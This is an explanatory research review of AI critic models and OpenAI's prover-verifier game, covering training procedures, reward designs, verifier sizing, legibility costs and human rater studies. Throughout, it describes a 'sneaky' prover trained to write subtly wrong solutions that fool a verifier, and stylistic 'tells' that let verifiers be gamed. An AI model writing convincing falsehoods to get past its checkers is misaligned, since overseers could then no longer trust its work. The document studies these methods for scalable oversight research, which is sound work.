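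Xie and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters over many rounds. Let x be the share of programs that are correct, a the chance that a correct program stays correct after a critique, and b the chance that an incorrect one becomes correct. After one round, the share is ax + b(1 − x). With more rounds, it approaches b / (1 − a + b) whatever the starting share. At that limit, the critic breaks as many programs as it fixes. The limit is 75 percent for a strong critic with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and 33 percent for a weak critic with a = 0.7 and b = 0.15.

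This weakness is hard to see on difficult competition problems, because when more than nine in ten programs are wrong, a critic that always complains is nearly always right that the program is wrong. People who rate chatbot answers see many more correct programs. On an easier benchmark where 78 percent of the programs already worked, CTRL's advice fixed 2.4 percent and broke 1.4 percent, a gain of only one percentage point.

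To deal with unreliable complaints, NVIDIA's team had three to five people review each answer and kept the three reviews that agreed most about how helpful it was. When the team inspected early reviews, the outliers tended to be mistaken. This filter is reasonable for ordinary chat answers, but it could be harmful when bugs are subtle. If four reviewers call a program perfect and the fifth notices that it opens files outside the permitted directory, the filter removes the only useful review. Anyone who wants to train a bug finder on such data should check the outliers instead of dropping them.

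### Whether the critics help people judge

Rewards based on tests and rewards based on human ratings can favor different critiques. In the "/safedir" example, the faulty program passes if no test includes a similarly named directory. Under CTRL's reward, a critic gets the same reward for calling the program correct as for finding the security hole, as long as the revised program still passes. CriticGPT's contractors could give a higher rating to the critique that finds the hole.

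A critique can also help a model fix a program without helping a person judge it. "Start again with a different data structure" may lead to a working program even if the critic has misunderstood what was wrong with the old one, but a rater who has to accept or reject the original program learns little from that advice. CTRL encourages larger rewrites than an untrained critic, judging by how little the revised programs resemble the originals. The revised programs also ran out of time more often on LiveCodeBench, in 16.6 percent of cases compared with 10.5 percent for first attempts.

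Xie and colleagues' results give some evidence of this difference. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, to measure how well the critic's verdicts separated working programs from failing ones. Averaged over the two kinds of program, the score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the warm-up stage, then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning. Yet almost all of the improvement in revised programs came from reinforcement learning. It taught the critic to give advice another model could use but barely improved its verdicts, which are the part a human rater most needs.

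Results from the OpenHands project give a second reason to be cautious about tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether scores from critics trained only on benchmark tasks predicted what happened to real code. They report AUC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and these critics got between 0.45 and 0.48. A critic trained on whether developers merged the code reached 0.58, and one trained on code survival reached 0.69.

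This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tests, because benchmark tasks also differ from real sessions in other ways. For example, a benchmark task is usually a single request, while a real user may make several and change direction between them. Code survival is an imperfect standard too, since developers delete correct code when their plans change. Even so, a researcher who trains a critic on benchmark tests can't assume it will recognize code that developers want to keep.

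Critics trained on tests may still be useful to people. Elasky and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest that a critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and tests are an inexpensive way to teach that. The missing step is to show people the critiques and see whether their verdicts improve.

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no direct replication of OpenAI's experiment on human assistance. Related experiments with developers, such as the one by Tufano and colleagues, used a general chat model instead of a trained critic. The search may have missed a replication, or a company may have run one privately.

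NVIDIA's team did include people in a small test, but it measured whether they preferred the improved answers, while CriticGPT's experiment measured whether people found more of the problems in unimproved ones. Eight employees compared answers from an ordinary model with answers from the full feedback and editing system. In 44 valid comparisons, they rated the system's answer better in 16, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9 percent of the time. The questions came from general conversation, not programming. The system also picked the best of many drafts, so the result doesn't show what the feedback itself contributed.

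### Reliance on the 2024 paper

Judging by citations, the CriticGPT paper had a modest influence on these projects. Xie and colleagues cite it as a precedent for studying code and as an example of a critic that learns from human feedback, an approach they set out to avoid. DeepSeekMath-V2 and HelpSteer3 don't cite it, though HelpSteer3 cites the 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues for its finding that models can improve their answers when given good feedback.

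Citations are a rough measure of influence, since researchers can absorb an idea without naming its source. Reuse of data is easier to assess. CTRL took its problems from TACO, NVIDIA its questions from public conversations, and DeepSeek its problems from a mathematics competition website. It is impossible to know how many would have built on CriticGPT's data if it had been available to them.

The OpenHands project is the most interesting comparison with OpenAI's decision to withhold everything, because its critic also learned from users' private sessions and its developers still published the weights, the labeling prompts and the code for processing sessions. Their list of releases doesn't include the sessions themselves. A small model that outputs scores is probably less likely to repeat private text than one that writes critiques and quotes code. Shao and colleagues also published the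 prompts for their verifier and meta-verifier.

### Why human data is now the larger gap

An outsider no longer needs GPT-4's weights to start from a capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between models that anyone can download and the best closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

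A model three months behind the closed models of late 2026 is far more capable than the GPT-4 models of 2024. Even in 2024, open models were not far behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released less than a month after OpenAI announced CriticGPT, was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure.

A combined index may not reflect how well a model finds bugs. Cybersecurity is a closer match, and the gap between open and closed models is larger there. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports for the research group Epoch AI that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Neither point changes the conclusion for someone rebuilding a critic from 2024, because open models that trail by seven months are still well ahead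 of GPT-4.

Computing power is a more serious limit. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and few universities could train a model of that size with reinforcement learning. The rest can use smaller open models, as the CTRL and OpenHands teams did.

Better open models only partly make up for the missing human data. HelpSteer3 fills some of the gap with a large set of human reviews, but there is still no comparable public dataset of rankings by experienced programmers who knew which bugs a program contained, or of verdicts people reached with and without a trained critic. A language model can imitate a rater, and the meta-verifier shows that this can work well for checking complaints. But a model's imitation can't establish whether a human rater would have been misled.

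OpenAI's own data has also lost some of its value since 2024. Contractors tried to insert bugs that ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT would miss, and current open models would probably catch many of them. The data would still help check the published results, but a lab training a new critic would do better to pay programmers to write bugs that current open models miss.

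## Running the prover-verifier game

A shortage of human data holds back critics, but it matters less for prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues ran with known answers instead of human ratings.

### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

Every problem in the game has one known answer. A solution is text that ends in a final answer, and grading software counts it as correct if that answer matches the known one, regardless of the reasoning. The verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that the solution is correct. A solution is convincing if its score is high.

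The 2021 definitions of completeness and soundness applied to yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues adapted them to written solutions:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier scores it 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every prover from the same model family, the verifier scores the prover's solution 0 if it is incorrect.

Soundness is less demanding when it is limited to one model family, because the verifier only has to withstand text from models like the one whose answers people will use, not every text anyone could write. A prover fails completeness if it gets a single problem wrong, even if the verifier catches the error. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this mixes correctness into the definition of checkability. A model could fail some problems and still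 give checkable solutions to the rest.

The paper's Theorem 1 connects the two properties to a game. The verifier's aim is to score solutions accurately, on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky ones. The prover's reward must meet two conditions:

- A solution that fits its role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) always earns more than one that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher verifier score earns more.

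The verifier commits to a scoring rule first, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the verifier chose the best rule given how the prover will respond, the result is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are part of such an equilibrium exactly when they are complete and sound.

The order of play matters. Anil and colleagues showed that if the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, one stable outcome is that the verifier ignores the prover, because neither can start a useful exchange alone.

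To prove this, suppose the pair is complete and sound. Then the verifier makes no errors, so it can't improve, and the helpful prover already earns the maximum. The sneaky prover can't improve either, because every incorrect solution scores 0 and a correct one would earn less.

Suppose instead that the game is in equilibrium and the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it sees. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that one. In equilibrium, neither prover can increase its reward by switching, so the pair must be complete and sound.

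Language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model picks its words partly at random and can represent only some of those rules. The proof also requires a verifier that can reach zero error, which a small network usually can't. Even where an equilibrium exists, Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that training will find it efficiently.

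*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that equilibria of the 2021 version of the game no longer coincide with valid proof systems once restrictions such as fixed rules are dropped. It also points out that ordinary training lowers a model's average error, while soundness concerns the worst case. A verifier that misjudges one solution in a million has a very low average error, but a sneaky prover is rewarded for finding that one solution.

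Kirchner and colleagues therefore aim for an approximation. The helpful prover should usually be correct, and the verifier should accept most of its correct solutions. The verifier should rarely accept incorrect solutions that a prover finds with limited training.

### One round of training

Before the first round, the researchers split the training problems at random into two equal halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover. If both models trained on the same problems, the verifier could memorize the answers and score the prover's solutions without checking the reasoning. Each round then has five steps:

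1. Collect solutions to the verifier's problems, half of them correct and half incorrect. In round 0, they all come from the starting prover, whose natural mistakes supply the incorrect ones. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these, and the number per problem stays the same.
2. Reset the verifier to its starting weights and train it on these solutions.
3. Reset the prover to its starting weights. For each of the prover's problems, choose the helpful or sneaky role at random and use the matching prompt.
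4. Have the prover write a batch of solutions. Grade them, score them with the verifier, which no longer changes, and update the prover with PPO. Repeat this step with new problems.
5. Stop when incorrect solutions from the sneaky role score as high on average as correct ones from the helpful role. Have the prover write solutions to the verifier's problems for the next round.

Only the collection of solutions carries over from one round to the next. In each round, the prover trains against a fixed verifier, so the verifier in effect moves first. The next verifier then trains on the solutions that fooled the last one, so the same trick stops working and the prover has to find another. OpenAI says training ends once the sneaky prover can no longer find incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

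In some experiments, the team instead trained the prover for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round and saw no important difference. Fixed rounds are simpler to run, but stopping early saves computing power and gives a measure of progress, the number of steps the sneaky prover needs to succeed.

The verifier's scores for both prover roles rise steadily during a round. The helpful role also becomes more accurate for most of the round, then loses some accuracy near the end. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happens because both roles share the same weights, which are also being trained to produce wrong answers. They evaluated the last version of the helpful prover from each round. An outside researcher could save several versions during each round and choose the one that is most accurate on separate problems.

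Sneaky solutions change over the rounds. One from round 1, for a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after a sale, includes a discussion of the word "lemonade" and its meaning, and speculation about the seller's relatives. The verifier still gave it a high score.

The error in a late solution from round 3 is much harder to find. Two roommates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The prover divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake, and the prover concludes that each roommate pays $100 instead of $75.

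Some late solutions are less subtle. In another from round 3, the prover states that November has 11 days. To measure the overall trend, the researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed near the bottom of the scale, which suggests that later solutions still contained a detectable flaw but were sounder elsewhere.

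### The verifier's loss

For training, the verifier produces a score V that can be any number, not only one between 0 and 1. The loss compares a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem:

loss = −log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + λ × (average of V²)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the formula that ordinary reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The minus sign missing from the paper has been restored. The first term is 0.13 if the correct solution scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the incorrect solution scores two points higher.

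The first term depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for one problem would leave it unchanged. The second term keeps scores from drifting by pulling them toward zero, and λ sets how strongly. In early experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that a standard loss grading each solution separately led to the same overall behavior, so outside researchers can use whichever loss is easier to implement.

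### Three rewards for the prover

The team tried three rewards. All of them also include a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The *signed relative convincingness* (SRC) reward gave the best results. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the software subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. The reward then depends on this centered score:

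- If it is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward equals the centered score.
- If it is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is minus the centered score.
- If it is zero or below, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution fits.

Under the *correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC) reward, a solution that fits the prover's role receives its verifier score, and any other solution receives a fixed penalty of −2.

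The third reward is the verifier's score alone, with no roles. The paper calls this version iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. It resembles ordinary RLHF, except that the researchers retrain the reward model every round.

Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, and they are alternately correct and incorrect. The average is 0.5. In a real run each role has its own batch, but using the same four solutions for both makes the rewards easier to compare:

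| Solution | Verifier score | Centered score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D, incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Solution C shows the main difference between the SRC and CGC rewards. It is correct but unconvincing, and in the helpful role SRC gives it a lower reward than the incorrect solution B. This violates the theorem's first condition. CGC meets that condition as long as every verifier score is above −2.

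PPO reinforces solutions that earn more than expected. If the expected reward is the average of the four, it is −0.25 for SRC and −0.5 for CGC in the helpful role. Training therefore makes C less likely under SRC and more likely under CGC. Under SRC, the prover has to be right and also write in a way that the verifier finds more convincing than the prover's other attempts.

The SRC reward depends on the scale of the verifier's scores. If scores for one problem differ by only a tenth of a point, the flat −1 outweighs everything else, and the prover has little incentive to make its above-average solutions fit its role. If they differ by ten points, −1 is barely a penalty. Kim and Lee avoid this problem by rescaling the scores in each batch to a standard spread. The batch also needs at least two solutions, because a single solution always has a centered score of zero and earns −1.

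### When the verifier learns style

The CGC reward fits the theory better but did worse in practice. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing more slowly. The number of steps it needed to fool the verifier should have risen, but it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles drifted into different styles. By the end of a round, most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect. If they also differ in style, the next verifier can separate correct from incorrect solutions by recognizing which role wrote them, without checking any math. For example, if helpful solutions began with "First" and sneaky ones with "To solve this", a verifier that learned only this difference would do very well on its training data, but the next sneaky prover could fool it by starting with "First".

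Anil and colleagues had warned of the same problem in 2021 and called such a clue the prover's "tell". The clue can be much cruder than an opening phrase. In Kim and Lee's variant of the game, an untrained sneaky model ended one wrong solution with a claim that the verifier was sure to be convinced.

To test the explanation, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones at regular points during training. They measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the SRC reward, the AUC came close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, the classifier could easily tell the two kinds of solution apart in every round.

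This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that style caused the poor results. The researchers may not have found the best settings for CGC, and they reused the mix of solutions that they had tuned for SRC. More rounds might also have helped. Still, the classifier takes little compute to train, and an outsider should run it every round, because high verifier accuracy means little if the classifier can easily separate the roles.

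An outsider could also try balancing correct and incorrect solutions within each role, so that style no longer predicts correctness. This would require many more samples, because the sneaky prover gives few correct answers by the end of a round.

The goodharting version has no roles to tell apart, and it made verifiers more robust. Each round ended when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent, and later rounds usually took longer to reach that point. But the verifiers did not always get better at resisting provers trained with the other two rewards, and the team found no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to check.

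### How large the verifier should be

The main experiment used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The team also varied the verifier's size and kept the prover the same.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result with the SRC reward |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak prover, solutions hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, stable training throughout the range |
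| Equal | Accurate prover, but solutions hard to follow and a verifier that did not become more robust |

The smallest verifier rewarded nonsense. When asked for the age of Shawna's father, the prover repeated phrases about introducing "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all. Their explanation for the equal-sized pair is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

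The limits of the workable range are uncertain. The team reports no SRC runs between 1/60 and equal size, so it's unclear whether a verifier with a tenth of the prover's compute would work. Success within the range means that the training curves looked similar. The main human study tested only the prover from the 1/1,000 pair.

Outsiders usually choose models by parameter count, and pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of training text. If a developer scales both in proportion, a model with a thousandth of the compute has about 1/32 of the parameters, since 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000. A 70-billion-parameter prover would then need a verifier with about 2 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter prover would need one with about 220 million. At the top of the range, where the verifier has 1/60 of the prover's compute, the verifiers would have about 9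 billion and 900 million parameters.

Many small models are trained on far more text than this assumes, so their training compute is closer to the prover's than their parameter counts suggest. Outside researchers should therefore calculate compute using the published amount of training text.

### Whether the verifier became harder to fool

The sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to find convincing wrong solutions. This could mean that the verifier had improved, or that the shared weights slowed the sneaky role. To distinguish these explanations, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers, using each of the three rewards, to play only the sneaky role against verifiers saved from different rounds.

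These attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. From round 1 on, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to the SRC and goodharting attacks until round 4. An attack with the SRC or CGC reward counted as successful once 95 percent of the attacker's solutions were wrong and they scored as high on average as correct solutions from the helpful prover.

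The main experiment therefore did not use the most robust size. Outside researchers who mainly want a reliable verifier should probably start closer to 1/100.

In a second test, the verifier picked the best of many solutions to a problem, half of them correct. Picking from a large set is difficult because the verifier chooses wrongly if it scores even one incorrect solution above all the correct ones. If it gives its highest score to one incorrect solution in 1,000 on average, a set with 10 incorrect solutions has a 1 percent chance of including one with that score, and a set with 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Verifiers from later rounds chose correctly more often. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to check.

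Neither test comes close to proving soundness. An attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000. The team also tried only attackers that learned from the verifier's scores, not attacks that use its internal workings. Anil and colleagues ran tougher tests in this respect, because they also adjusted the prover's messages directly to fool a frozen verifier. Such adjustments are harder with text, because it can only change by whole tokens.

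### The legibility tax

To measure how much accuracy is lost by making solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained another copy of the prover only to get the right final answer. The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round but never matched that copy. According to OpenAI, training with the verifier produced half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, while people could still check the solutions accurately.

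The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, which Kim and Lee read as about 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the legibility tax. If the helpful prover kept exactly half of the gain, the starting model must have been right about 40 percent of the time.

It is hard to tell how much of this loss comes from checkability itself. The helpful prover shared its weights with a sneaky one, and the researchers measured the helpful prover's accuracy at the end of each round, when it dropped. Its training also restarted every round, and the early stop may have left it with less training than the other model.

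The comparison also depends on when the other model's training stopped. Its solutions became harder to follow as training went on, so an earlier version would have been less accurate but easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. An outsider could instead plot accuracy against legibility for many saved versions of both models, which would show whether the game produces more legible solutions at every level of accuracy.

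Another cause may be that the prover has to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear solution, as Kim and Lee later did. Models that reason freely seem to have a related problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.39), across 12 open reasoning models, between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped weaker models reach the right answer.

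### Settings the paper leaves open

Someone who follows the procedure still has to choose several settings without guidance. Each bad choice should leave its own signs:

| Setting | What the paper gives | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | Only the ratio of compute | Verifier too weak: accuracy swings and solutions fill with empty phrases. Verifier too strong: accuracy rises, but later verifiers are no harder to fool |
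| Prover's learning rate and drift penalty | ChatGPT defaults, without values | Too cautious: the sneaky role fails even in the first round. Too aggressive: text becomes repetitive or reaches the length limit |
| Share of solutions from each earlier round | Tuned for one verifier size, without values | Too few old solutions: early tricks work again. Too few new ones: the latest trick keeps working |
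| Strength of the pull toward zero (λ) | No value | Scores spread so little or so much that the −1 penalty is far too large or too small |

Only the signs for model size come from OpenAI's experiments. The others follow from how the training works.

The first round is the most informative. OpenAI reports that the sneaky prover easily fooled the verifier at first. If an outsider's sneaky prover can't do this in the first round, the most likely explanation is that the prover isn't learning, not that the verifier is already robust. In later rounds, the sneaky prover could also fail because it has stopped learning or because the verifier has become sound, and the results would look the same. A separate attack that trains only the sneaky prover, at a higher learning rate, can help show which has happened.

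Kirchner and colleagues judged each mix of old and new solutions by whether robustness increased from round to round. A verifier of a different size may need a different mix. To test a mix, an outside researcher can save the most convincing wrong solutions from every round and score them all with each new verifier. If solutions from round 1 regain high scores in round 4, the mix contains too few old solutions.

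Kim and Lee publish a full set of values for their variant, which is a reasonable place to start. They set λ to 0.005 and the drift penalty to 0.001, and they had the prover write four solutions per problem. Each round's solutions had twice the weight of the previous round's. Their learning rates were 0.00005 for the prover and 0.00002 for the verifier. They trained only a small set of added weights in the prover, so someone training the whole model would probably need a lower rate.

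OpenAI started with models without the extensive training that turns a model into a chatbot. Outsiders who start with a chat model should read some sneaky solutions before training, because the model may refuse to write a wrong answer, or may write one and point out the flaw. Either would make sneaky solutions easy for the verifier to spot.

### The need for known answers

The procedure uses the known answers to sort solutions for the verifier, to reward the prover in both roles, and to decide when a round should end, so a wrong answer does damage in either half of the dataset. It teaches the verifier to reject correct solutions if it is in the verifier's half. In the prover's half, it can deny the helpful role a reward for a correct solution and give the sneaky role a reward for the same text. A sample of any machine-written problems is therefore worth checking by hand, even though OpenAI's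 synthetic ones caused no visible harm.

Grading only the final answer also means that a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, so the verifier learns to accept it and the helpful prover can earn reward for it. Flawed solutions with correct answers are probably uncommon in arithmetic problems, where a wrong step usually changes the result, but they would be a serious problem with yes-or-no questions, where a prover can guess the right answer half the time.

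Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to work wherever there is a fixed set of possible final answers, and they name harder math and programming as next steps. In programming, tests could replace known answers, although a wrong program can pass incomplete tests. The method also needs tasks where a written explanation can support the answer. Recognizing faces is a poor fit, for example, because people can rarely explain in words how they do it.

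The researchers hope that a prover trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to problems without them. They could not test this because they trained on a single dataset of fairly easy, standardized problems. An outsider could test it cheaply by training on arithmetic problems and then measuring whether the verifier still separates correct from incorrect solutions on a different kind of problem with hidden answers.

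## Testing whether people can check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover against a small verifier in the hope that people would find its solutions easier to check too. They tested this with 75 raters, who made 15,983 judgments under time pressure. The results support this for solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role, but the evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a much weaker pilot study.

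### The main study

The raters judged solutions to test problems from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a model trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Kirchner and colleagues took up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each source. They assigned solutions at random but gave every rater a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. OpenAI paid raters for completing tasks and never told them whether a verdict was right.

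Raters had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. In the paper's sample task, a container holds five animals, and the solution gives their correct total weight, 260 pounds. But it also calls the pink frog "a green toad" and adds six numbers two at a time in one very long equation. Under the instructions, raters should be lenient about language, so they should overlook the wrong description of the frog, but they still have to follow the equation within the 45 seconds.

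Raters reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI says they made nearly twice as many errors. The paper plots the raters' accuracy but doesn't give the figures, so the drop in percentage points is uncertain.

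Over the rounds of the game, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and took less time to reach correct verdicts. By the end, its solutions were easier to check than those of a model trained for correctness alone, but no easier than the starting model's. Solutions from the early rounds were therefore probably harder to check than the starting model's. The final prover was also correct more often than the starting model, though the improvement was smaller than training for correctness alone would have given.

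The choice of problems may have affected these comparisons. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues dropped about a third of the problems because a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. A model that solves a problem 99.9 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of getting all 128 attempts right. If the team applied the rule to each model separately, raters saw harder problems from more accurate models. That would exaggerate the harm from training for correctness, but it would make the helpful prover's progress more impressive, because its accuracy was rising too. A replication could remove this effect by using the same problems for every model.

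Excluding the four raters who did no better than chance matters less. If the other 71 averaged 80 percent accuracy and every rater judged the same number of solutions, including the four would lower the average only to 78.4 percent.

The time limit probably matters more. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with no time limit spent an average of 65 seconds on plain-text solutions to problems from the same public set, although they also had to locate any error. Many of OpenAI's raters must have decided before they had checked everything, and the instructions warn them of this. Solutions from the correctness-only model were also longer, so some of the raters' extra errors may be due to length rather than confusing reasoning. Repeating OpenAI's study with limits of 45 seconds and three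 minutes would help separate the two.

An average accuracy also combines the ability to accept correct solutions with the ability to reject incorrect ones. Raters who accept 75 percent of correct solutions and reject 75 percent of incorrect ones score 75 percent, but so do raters who accept 95 percent of correct solutions and reject only 55 percent of incorrect ones. The second group would be much worse at oversight. Training a prover to be convincing could plausibly make people more likely to accept solutions whether or not they are correct, and the individual judgments would show whether it did.

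### The pilot study of sneaky solutions

The incorrect solutions in the main study were ordinary mistakes by the starting model, the correctness-only model and the helpful prover. Testing soundness requires solutions written to fool the checker, and only the earlier pilot showed those to people.

In the pilot, ten raters had one minute to judge each solution. They judged most sneaky solutions correctly, but were less accurate on those from later rounds. On solutions from the version of the game that rewards only the verifier's score, their accuracy did not differ significantly across the first three rounds.

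The raters worked through the rounds in order over about a month, so their experience increased with the round number. If they got tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had not become more deceptive. If they got better with practice, the later solutions had a larger effect than the pilot suggests. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, but the abstract presents the decline in accuracy on sneaky solutions alongside the main result without mentioning it.

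A reliable decline would strengthen the case for using the sneaky prover to train critics, but it would also mean that the prover was learning to mislead people while it trained against a machine. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether people catch enough of the solutions from late in training, so a better study should measure how many they catch.

### What a replication would cost

At 45 seconds each, 15,983 judgments take at most 200 hours. A study with a narrower aim needs far fewer. The number of independent judgments needed in each group to tell two accuracies p₁ and p₂ apart is approximately

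n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 72.5 and 77.5 percent, n is about 1,200, which takes 15 hours per group. An accuracy near 75 percent is a reasonable guess for this kind of task because Zhou and colleagues' students averaged 73.5 percent on plain text.

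The formula is valid only if the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If each rater judges m solutions per group and the correlation between those judgments is r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many judgments. With 40 solutions and a correlation of 0.05, that is about three times as many. Judgments of the same problem are also correlated, so it's better to use many problems than to collect many verdicts on a few. It also helps to have every rater judge solutions from every model, because differences between strict and lenient raters then largely cancel out.

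One study offers a guide to how much to pay participants. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) recruited 80 people with university degrees through the website Prolific and paid them £11 an hour, plus up to £5 for high scores.

| Study | Judgments | Hours | Pay at £11 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, independent judgments | 2,400 | 30 | £330 |
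| Three groups, three times as many judgments each | 10,800 | 135 | £1,485 |
| As many judgments as OpenAI | 15,983 | 200 | £2,200 |

The three groups could be the starting model, the correctness-only model and the helpful prover from the last round. These figures leave out instructions, breaks, bonuses and website fees, but even twice the largest amount is under £5,000.

Redoing the pilot properly would require about as many judgments as the first or second row. Raters would see sneaky solutions from an early and a late round in random order, mixed with correct solutions so that no one could score well by rejecting everything.

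Secrecy therefore does little to prevent a new human study. OpenAI published the instructions, the time limit and a sample task, and paying raters costs less than many academic computing budgets. Training the models that write the solutions costs more, and OpenAI's unpublished settings add to that work. But a team that has already trained a prover faces only the effort of recruiting raters, building a timed website and usually getting ethics approval. Kim and Lee, who trained their own variant of the game, list a human evaluation as future work. Secrecy does stop outsiders from reanalyzing the judgments OpenAI collected and from showing its solutions to new raters.

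### Whether people and small models struggle with the same solutions

None of the later studies described here trained a prover against a small verifier and then tested whether people could check the prover's solutions. Several examine whether small models are good substitutes for human checkers, with mixed results.

The closest comparison comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They recruited 19 university students who had passed a test of math and English, and gave each student 16 answers to competition-style math problems. The students saw only the final answer for half of the problems, and also saw the model's explanation for the rest. They had up to four minutes per problem and earned more if they were accurate.

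Students judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one. With about 150 judgments in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Three small commercial models did the same task, and their accuracy rose from 55.0 to 84.8 percent when they saw the explanation. Much of the contrast with the students comes from how the team chose the problems. Half were cases where model judgments based on the answer alone had been wrong, so the models were bound to start near 50 percent. When the models could reason before judging, they reached 85.0 percent without any explanation.

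The agreement between the students and the models on individual solutions is more relevant to the game. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When both saw the explanation, kappa was 0.50. A small model's verdict therefore helps predict a person's, but the two still differ often enough that a prover could learn to write solutions that one accepts and the other rejects.

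Zhu and colleagues then used the small models to judge solutions from seven models of different sizes. Wrong answers from the more accurate models tended to be harder to catch. The researchers also followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. After Tulu was trained on example answers, seeing its explanations led the judges to reject 72 percent of the wrong grade-school answers they had accepted without an explanation. After Tulu was further trained on people's preferences, that fell to 60 percent. This fits the worry that training on ratings makes errors more convincing, but the judges here were models rather than people.

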